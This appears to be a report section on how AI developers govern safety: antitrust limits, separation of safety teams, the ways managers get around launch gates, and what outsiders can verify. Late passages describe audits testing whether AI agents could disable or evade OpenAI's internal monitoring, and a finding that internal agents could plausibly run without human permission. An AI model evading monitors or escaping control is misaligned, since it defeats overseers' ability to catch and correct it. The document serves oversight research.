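American law makes it risky for competitors to agree on restraint. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between rivals to produce less or release products later can look like a cartel. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

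The subscribers have to show that an agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to support such a claim. Each company may lawfully delay its own models, and its leaders may say in public that others should too. The legal risk begins when companies promise one another to delay, or exchange detailed plans.

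An agreement among AI developers to slow down could violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to design unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Developers that justified a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would face less legal risk with shared testing standards that leave each company free to set its own pace, or with limits that Congress imposed.

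Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to work on safety. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can improve its own tests without permission but cannot safely make its delay depend on a rival's promise. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even a failed lawsuit can discourage useful cooperation, since lawyers will tell executives to say less to one another.

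### What happened when banks separated their analysts

The closest test of separating judgement from revenue took place on Wall Street. Banks employ analysts to tell investors which shares to buy. In the 1990s they also earned large fees by selling companies' shares and arranging their mergers, and those companies disliked bad reviews. Some analysts publicly praised shares they privately considered worthless.

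In April 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by American regulators. The settlement stopped investment bankers from influencing analysts' pay or choosing which companies they covered, and it kept analysts out of meetings to win banking business. Research and investment banking needed separate reporting lines, and a lawyer or compliance officer had to attend many of their conversations. The banks also had to spend $432.5 million of the total buying their customers research from independent firms.

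Analysts' recommendations became less favorable. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) found that 74% of recommendations were to buy and 2% to sell in mid-2000. By June 2003 the figures were 42% and 17%. Share prices had crashed in between, and other new rules had required banks to publish the distribution of their ratings, so the whole change cannot be attributed to the settlement.

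*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that before the reforms separating research from investment banking, analysts were more likely to recommend a company if their own bank did business with it. Afterwards, this difference disappeared for optimistic ratings, but these analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. That reluctance is the more important finding for an AI company, which needs its safety researchers to report bad news.

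*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that the bias fell substantially at banks that had signed the settlement but remained strong at the others, even though new industry rules with similar aims applied to them. The banks that signed were larger and had just been through a public scandal, so they may have changed for other reasons too. Still, the comparison suggests that a barrier works much better when a court order and the threat of further punishment support it.

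The reforms had drawbacks. Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations became less informative overall, perhaps partly because many banks replaced five-point rating scales with three-point ones. Guan, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Regulations and Brain Drain* that star analysts became more likely to leave the profession. Banking fees had paid for much of the research, and the banks had less reason to pay for it once analysts could no longer help win business.

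The banks could not easily remove the barrier. In 2010 they asked to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone. Regulators agreed, but the judge refused. But rules alone did not stop every abuse. In 2014 the industry's regulator fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for letting analysts help compete for a role in a planned sale of shares by the retailer Toys "R" Us.

These studies moderately support the claim that separating people who judge from people who sell reduces bias, if someone outside the company enforces the separation. They provide much less support for separating all frontier research from revenue pressure. An analyst needs only a salary and some data, and a bank can choose to replace the lost banking fees. No developer has found a comparable replacement for the customer and investor money that pays for its chips.

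### What separated researchers lose

Employees of AI developers reasonably object to separation because researchers who stay away from products learn less about how models fail, and product managers may ignore advice from a team they rarely meet. OpenAI discovered new failures in its model built for long tasks only after employees started using it. A separate safety team working with an older model would probably have missed them.

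Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, is the classic warning that distance from headquarters can make it harder for researchers to influence products. Its scientists, thousands of kilometres from headquarters, built a personal computer with windows and a mouse in 1973. Xerox didn't bring out a commercial version until 1981, and Apple did far more with the idea. Distance didn't make influence impossible, though, as the same centre also developed the laser printer, which earned Xerox a fortune.

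Some evidence also favours keeping research at some distance from product divisions. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, Organization Structure, and the Development of Corporate Technological Knowledge*, found that inventions from companies with centralised research influenced later technology more widely than those from companies whose product divisions ran the research. Companies that want basic research may choose to centralise it, so the structure may not be the cause. The finding also concerns influence on later technology, which matters less for a safety team than being able to change a product before launch.

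Separation can therefore make a safety team more honest but less well informed. In the earlier invented example, staff notice 80% of dangers and report 70% of those, so 56% of dangers reach someone with authority. If separation raised reporting to 90% but lowered noticing to 60%, only 54% would reach them. If the separated team kept full access to the models and still noticed 80% of dangers, reporting 90% of those would raise the figure to 72%.

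A developer can get most of the benefit of separation, and avoid most of the loss, by making the team's pay, budget and managers independent of the product business while keeping its work integrated. Testers can sit beside the engineers, use the newest internal models and read incident reports, while a board committee sets their budget and pay. Product managers could respond to the testers' findings in writing but could not edit them or decide which testers get promoted. Over time the testers may still come to share the engineers' enthusiasm for the next launch, so the company would need to rotate some of them and bring in others from outside.

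## How staff and managers get around safety gates

Some workarounds are deliberate, while others come from people who are in a hurry and believe, often correctly, that nothing will go wrong. Testers who sit beside the engineers and want the launch to go well may help a model past a safety rule without feeling that they have broken it.

### Why workarounds need no bad intent

Suppose a model is due out on Tuesday and its safety review needs another ten days. Everyone on the project knows the date and the consequences of missing it, but not whether the remaining tests would find a problem. Those tests usually find nothing, so a manager who trims them usually sees no harm and has reason to trim again. If ten launch teams in a row each spend 10% less time on testing than the team before, testing time falls by about 65% without anyone having proposed a cut that large.

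The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar drift at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

Reviewers also depend on the people they review, who supply the model, explain what it can do and often influence budgets and promotions. Jan Leike, whose safety team at OpenAI had to ask executives for its chips, wrote when he resigned that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Salib (2024) wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that either the company had abandoned safety for profit, or its unusual board and its compute pledge had always been for show.

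A third explanation, from organisational sociology, is that a company adopts a rule sincerely and then gradually stops following it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. These rules can get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep them formally but let daily practice depart from them, which sociologists call decoupling. Managers then rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. An AI company can decouple by recording that a model has "completed safety review" without anyone asking what problems the review could have detected.

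Later research supports part of this theory. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied large American companies that announced plans to buy back shares. Many did not carry out the plans, especially where the chief executive had more power over the board. A company with a dominant chief executive may likewise fail to follow its safety rules, although a promise to buy back shares is much easier to check.

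### Skipping review for a limited test

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. The board grew out of a joint process the two companies set up in 2021 to review powerful models. In 2023 Microsoft described the reviews as taking place before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Futurism reported that by late November 2022, more than two months before the Bing chatbot's Western launch, some testers were complaining on Microsoft's forum about behaviour that later became notorious.

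Microsoft did not at first reveal the Indian test, as Semafor noted in February 2023. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that the test had gone ahead without approval. Microsoft denied using an OpenAI model in India, then reversed its position, according to a letter to Sam Altman from two members of Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Microsoft then said that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model, and that the safety board had approved them afterwards.

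Small tests are a sensible way to find problems, and the people running this one may not have thought of it as a release. But the users in India were members of the public, and approval afterwards could not protect them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* points out that records of the chatbot's strange behaviour also entered the data used to train later models, so a limited test may have had lasting effects. A rule that applies to the first use by anyone outside the project would cover tests like this one. It would also close a larger gap, since most launch gates don't cover internal use.

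### Saying that a model has approval or does not need it

Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the board had approved only one of them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who also found that Altman had not told the directors about a test in India.

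The second account concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 successor to GPT-4. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*).

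Asked at the same trial whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner said that Altman could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation when the board raised a concern (Fortune, 2024). Each case could have been an honest mistake, since a lawyer's cautious remark can become a clearance by the time someone repeats it.

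The evidence is still fairly strong, because two people described similar conduct in separate incidents and one of them, Murati, was under oath. She now runs a competitor, and another competitor, Elon Musk, brought the lawsuit. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, which makes a grudge a less likely explanation.

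Mowshowitz, one of Altman's harsher critics, thinks that skipping a full review of GPT-4 Turbo "was not crazy". A modest update may well need less testing. But the reviewers should have made that decision, and a false report that lawyers had already made it would have kept the reviewers from considering it.

### Squeezing tests before a fixed date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

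OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was "just not the best way to do it", and that the company was rethinking its approach, as The Verge also reported. OpenAI may have kept every written promise, because its framework required tests but set no minimum time for them.

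Short tests can miss dangers that longer ones find. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which justifies a shorter schedule if the new tests cover the same dangers. One way to tell efficiency from evasion is to ask whether a surprising result would have delayed the launch. That seems doubtful when testing lasts a week and guests have already been invited to the launch.

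### Calling a release a preview or a minor update

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it its most intelligent model and labelling it "experimental". It published no safety document with the release. Within days, Google made the model free to all Gemini app users. It published a six-page model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks after the release.

Google told the technology site TechCrunch that it used experimental releases to gather feedback, that it had already tested this model for safety, and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. If so, the experimental label delayed only the documents. But Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new public releases, and millions of people could use this model despite its label.

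OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". It later added that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, a model it had already documented, and offered no new ways of interacting with users. OpenAI's defence is stronger than Google's because it is based on what the model could do rather than what the company called it. But the developer decides what counts as frontier, and an update can behave worse than its predecessor without being more capable, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in 2026.

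### Rewriting the rule

A company that cannot meet a safety rule can change it. In the most prominent example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, calls the new policy a downgrade under competitive pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments while rivals were "blazing ahead".

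In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change, its board approved it, and it added regular Risk Reports that the old policy had not required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept a delay that its policy no longer required. However, executives can end a voluntary pause whenever they like, and a pause in "general release" still allows restricted releases and internal use.

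In May 2025 Anthropic made a smaller revision that looks worse because of its timing. It narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards so that the standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but Anthropic cannot expect outsiders to take that on trust when it loosened the requirement so soon before having to meet it.

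OpenAI wrote an exception into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if people can get the same help from another. The argument is sound for some dangers, such as instructions for making a weapon, but much weaker for a model that might break out of its own developer's computers, since a rival's recklessness doesn't make an escape less likely.

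The same revision dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose), except when OpenAI planned to release their weights (the numbers that make up the model). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had left this out of its list of changes. Omitting a weakened commitment looks bad even if it was an oversight.

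Safety frameworks need revision because the first versions predate most of what developers know about their models, and a rule that requires useless tests wastes reviewers' time. A justified revision normally rests on evidence about the danger or the safeguard, and the developer would still defend it if no launch depended on it. By that standard, OpenAI had a reasonable case for treating GPT-4.1 more lightly, Anthropic's February rewrite is a real change of strategy that also suited the company, and Anthropic's May 2025 revision remains doubtful. Developers could remove much of the doubt by applying stricter rules immediately and looser rules only to models they have not yet started testing.

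### Boeing's certification staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on reviewers who work for the company they review, letting selected employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw their work. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

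These employees acted for the FAA when they signed a document, but Boeing paid and promoted them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the US House transportation committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

MCAS was the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. According to the committee's 2020 report, Boeing employees noted in 2013 that presenting it as a new function could bring more certification and training work. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

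A survey of perceived pressure doesn't measure how many unsafe approvals resulted. But the FAA has since alleged specific cases of managers pressuring these employees, including several at Boeing's South Carolina factory for which it proposed fines in 2020. That year Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and authorized it to fine companies that interfere with them. Boeing also changed whom the employees report to. An expert panel concluded in 2024 that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but still left some, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

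According to the FAA, pressure continued even under the stricter law. In September 2025 the agency proposed $3.1 million in fines for a range of violations. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery schedule, although the member had found that it did not comply with standards. Reviewers at AI developers have no comparable legal status, and no agency approves their appointment, so they are probably easier to pressure.

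### How exposed each lever is

The documented cases mostly concern launch gates, so the ratings for the other levers rest more on how they work than on a count of failures:

| Lever | Likeliest workaround | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety budgets and compute shares | Relabelling other work as safety | High |
| Veto rights | A limited test, a new label or a false report of approval | High, or moderate if software enforces the veto |
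| Pay tied to risk | Choosing easy measures or hiding incidents | High for safety scores, moderate for malus |
| Board composition | Keeping directors badly informed | Moderate |
| Separation of research from revenue | Informal pressure on testers | Moderate |

Budgets are the easiest to get around because managers can relabel compute without anyone having to lie about a particular model. Pay has a similar weakness where executives help choose the measures that determine their bonuses. Malus, the reduction or cancellation of bonuses not yet paid out, is harder to avoid if it depends on events that other people record.

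A manager cannot get around the board by relabeling a director, and changing who appoints the board usually takes a public legal step. But directors are still easy to mislead, as Altman's alleged report about the three GPT-4 enhancements illustrates. Separated testers are harder to pressure through their pay, but colleagues can still hint that they are letting the team down, and no rule can prohibit every such hint.

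### Which countermeasures help

An automatic hold is software that blocks a model's release to a new group of users until an authorised reviewer has signed. It works well against false reports of approval, because telling a colleague that the lawyers have agreed does not release the model. The hold should be tied to the model's weights, so that any altered version needs at least a quick decision about how much review it requires, regardless of its product name. It would also have to apply before a developer gives a model to a partner such as Microsoft, which can run the model on its own servers.

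Someone always has the technical ability to switch off a hold, and a signature does not prove that the tests were good. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, preferably one that expires within days unless a reviewer confirms it.

Sharma recommends written overrides for cases where an executive has the authority to go ahead despite a safety gate. In 2024, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a chart of who could veto a product and when someone could overrule them, and for every occasion on which a product had bypassed the safety process. A company that records each override before a launch could answer such questions quickly. Anyone claiming an exemption would also have to name whoever granted it, which might have settled the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo the same day. But a form that nobody reads will become the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan describe, so the overrides should go to directors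 who can question the executive.

Random checks work well against workarounds that look proper on paper, such as rushed tests and mislabelled compute. Suppose a company grants 40 exemptions from full review in a year and four of them are improper. An auditor who examines ten at random has about a 70% chance of picking at least one improper exemption. Managers do not know which exemptions the auditor will choose, so they have a reason to justify every one. The auditor needs access to the test results and the engineers, because an auditor who read only the exemption forms would miss most of the problems.

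Protected reporting matters most where a workaround leaves no record. OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline in March 2024, and Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received and how many had reached the board. California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous reports.

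OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to make such protection credible. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (CBS News, 2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

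OpenAI has not given enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right. A developer has secrets to protect, including security flaws that an attacker could use. But even if the dismissals were fair, the researchers' colleagues now have a reason to say less to evaluators. SB 53 may not help them, because a private non-profit like METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. A developer could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what staff may share with the evaluator. It could also require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who reviews its models for safety.

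## What outsiders can verify

The public learned only in 2024 that Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India had lacked approval, and Mira Murati's sworn account of the disputed GPT-4 Turbo exemption came only in 2026. Investors, regulators and rivals can rely on a company's safety rules only if they can check much sooner whether the company follows them.

### Existence, compliance and effect

Suppose a company says that a committee must approve every launch. A published policy shows that the rule exists. Approvals signed before each launch would show that the company follows it. To find out whether the rule changes decisions, an outsider would also have to compare what executives planned to release, before the committee's review, with what they released afterwards. A company could allow this comparison by recording the proposed date, safeguards and customers at the start of each review. No leading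 developer is known to publish such records.

Public evidence is fairly good on whether rules exist, patchy on whether companies follow them and very thin on whether they change decisions:

| Lever | Best public indicator | What stays hidden | Access that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budgets and compute shares | The company's own figures | How managers label work, and which requests they refuse | Several quarters of chip-scheduling records, including refusals |
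| Veto rights | Published policies and announced delays | Who decided, and whether executives wanted to launch | Committee minutes, launch proposals and records of overrides |
| Pay tied to risk | Annual statements on executive pay | Pay below the top few executives, and penalties the board considered but did not impose | Pay committee papers and safety reviewers' contracts |
| Board composition | Charters and securities filings | What directors hear and how they vote | Board papers and private interviews with directors |
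| Separation of research from revenue | Legal entities and published reporting lines | Informal pressure on testers | Interviews with testers, and drafts of their reports |

### Filings, charters and legal agreements

Securities filings are the most reliable public source on who controls a company, because investors can sue over false statements in them. Now that Anthropic is listed, it generally has four business days to report that a director has left or that it has amended its charter, so outsiders should learn quickly if a board seat that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills becomes vacant.

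A listed American company must also explain each year how it pays its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other highest-paid executives. It can leave out specific bonus targets if publishing them would help competitors. The head of safety may not be among the five, and the people who review models almost certainly won't be.

Filings are much less informative about launches. A company has to tell investors about events that matter to its finances, and a skipped safety review seldom does until something goes wrong. Alphabet's and Meta's filings cover the whole group, so readers can't separate an AI laboratory's safety spending from a much larger total. OpenAI is not listed, but its non-profit parent files a public tax return that names its directors and best-paid staff. These returns often appear almost a year after the period they cover.

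OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is better evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has real powers than an internal policy would be, because a court can enforce the agreement. But OpenAI notifies the attorney general, not the public, of changes. The attorney general can also demand records that no journalist could obtain, and is probably the outsider best placed to learn whether the committee has ever stopped anything.

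### Frameworks and system cards

Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework and see which promises the company removed. Steven Adler did this and found that OpenAI had changed its testing rules without listing the change. System cards add some evidence of compliance because they describe the tests a company ran and the results.

System cards can still mislead readers about the timing of external tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A reader who sees a long list of outside testers in a system card might assume that they finished before employees started using the model. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse.

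The most credible parts of a system card are those that make the company look bad, such as Anthropic's disclosure that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left that out. But readers still see only the unwelcome results the company chose to publish.

### Departures and whistleblowers

People leave AI companies for many reasons, including better offers, so a few resignations from a safety team are weak evidence that the company is careless about safety. If a tenth of a 25-person team left each year at a careful company and a fifth at a careless one, four departures in a year would be only about 1.3 times as likely at the careless company, which is almost no evidence. Eight would be about 35 times as likely. But real departures come in clusters, because colleagues follow a respected manager to a new employer,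 so even eight would be weaker evidence than that ratio suggests.

What employees say when they leave is more useful than how many leave. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power gave journalists something specific to check, and they found half a dozen people who could confirm it. But many departing employees have signed confidentiality agreements, and others may stay quiet because of unvested shares.

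Whistleblowers can reveal things that no filing would, such as an executive overruling a reviewer. But each sees only part of the company, and a regulator who receives a report may not be able to publish it. As of June 2026, only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Both scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. The index's reviewers also thought several companies' records fell short of their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

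Under California's SB 53, the attorney general will start publishing anonymised totals of employees' reports in 2027. The totals will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that companies have become more dangerous or that employees have started to trust the system. A company with no reports may have frightened its staff out of reporting.

### Publication counts and compute estimates

Companies rarely say how much they spend on safety research, so some people have tried to infer it from the companies' publications. A 2026 count covered 59 OpenAI blog posts since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 Google DeepMind papers since 2023. A language model sorted them by title into safety, capabilities and other work. The share classified as safety had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

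Readers soon found problems with the count. It had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research in fields such as biology, which lowers safety's share of its output but not the amount of safety research. The three companies' uncertainty ranges also overlapped or nearly did.

The most serious problem is that companies keep secret most of their work on making models more powerful. Suppose a company has 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects. If it publishes all 10 safety projects and only five of the others, safety makes up two thirds of its publications but only a tenth of its research. A company could raise safety's share of its publications just by publishing less of its capability work.

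Estimates of total compute have the opposite gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
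| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These totals combine research, training and serving customers, and don't show how much goes to safety. They are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's electrical capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 suggests a much lower figure, about 42% of OpenAI's.

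If Anthropic disclosed that safety research used, say, 50,000 H100 equivalents, outsiders could estimate that this was between 2.9% and 5.9% of the company's total compute. Without that disclosure, they cannot calculate the share.

The totals help in judging old promises, such as OpenAI's 20% pledge. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. A fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 1.2% of the 2025 amount. This comparison is rough, because the compute OpenAI counted as "secured" when it made the pledge may have included chips it had ordered but not received.

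### How outside raters judge the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence for its summer 2026 index until June 3. It used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Its panel graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, so every company could have done well. Reviewers chose how to weight the indicators within each area, and the overall score is an average of the six areas.

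| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F (0.65) | F | D |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and only one covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety above profit. Anthropic's B is therefore weak evidence about whether its Trust could stop a launch.

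The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without executives' agreement, and they noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. They also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. These comments all concern the wording of published rules, which is what outsiders can see.

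The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently check what companies report and has to assume it is true. A company that does good work in secret may get the same grade as one that does nothing. The institute also gives credit for two things in which it has a stake: answering its survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Both come under information sharing, so they affect the overall grades but not the governance grades. The evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face and the training pauses that followed.

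*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checked 16 companies' public disclosures against eight promises they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit. It might still have excellent security, and some secrecy about security is sensible. A company can't easily complain about being scored against its own promises, but this method favours vague promises, which are easier to satisfy. The study recommends that companies which make public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

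### What deeper access adds

A review of OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026 gives some idea of how much outsiders normally miss. OpenAI had already publicly described how it monitors its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. Two employees of AI safety organisations, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing whether this system worked. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

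METR's reviewers wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the review began. Nobody could have learned this from a system card. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this. The reviewers gave OpenAI's staff a 61-page report, while the public got a shorter account.

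Deep access can also support a company's claims. In a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, METR (2026) found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and security, but none that severely undermined the main claims in a risk report Anthropic had published. This gives readers more reason to trust the report.

An outside group can compare several companies and draw conclusions about the industry without exposing any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined public evidence with models and information that developers shared. It concluded that the developers' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

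OpenAI began a larger experiment in November 2026. Sam Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
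- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within agreed limits.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar problems (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

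Publication rules matter as much as access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

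This is a reasonable protection against gossip, but it would seriously hinder anyone studying vetoes. If an engineer told Apollo that an executive had dismissed a reviewer's objection, there might be no document to prove it, and OpenAI would then have to confirm a story that embarrassed it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. The four assessments also concentrate on models, tests and monitoring, and none is mainly about how OpenAI divides its compute, pays its managers or decides to launch.

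### Grades of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Otherwise an auditor might approve a well-protected product while the company leaves the model's weights exposed elsewhere. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Applied to structural levers, the levels would allow roughly these checks:

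| Level | Length | Access | What it could show about a lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff | That the rule exists |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Compute records, launch checklists, decision records and interviews across the company | Whether staff follow it |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with major decisions reviewed as they happen | Whether it changes decisions |
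| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Whether the company is faking the evidence |

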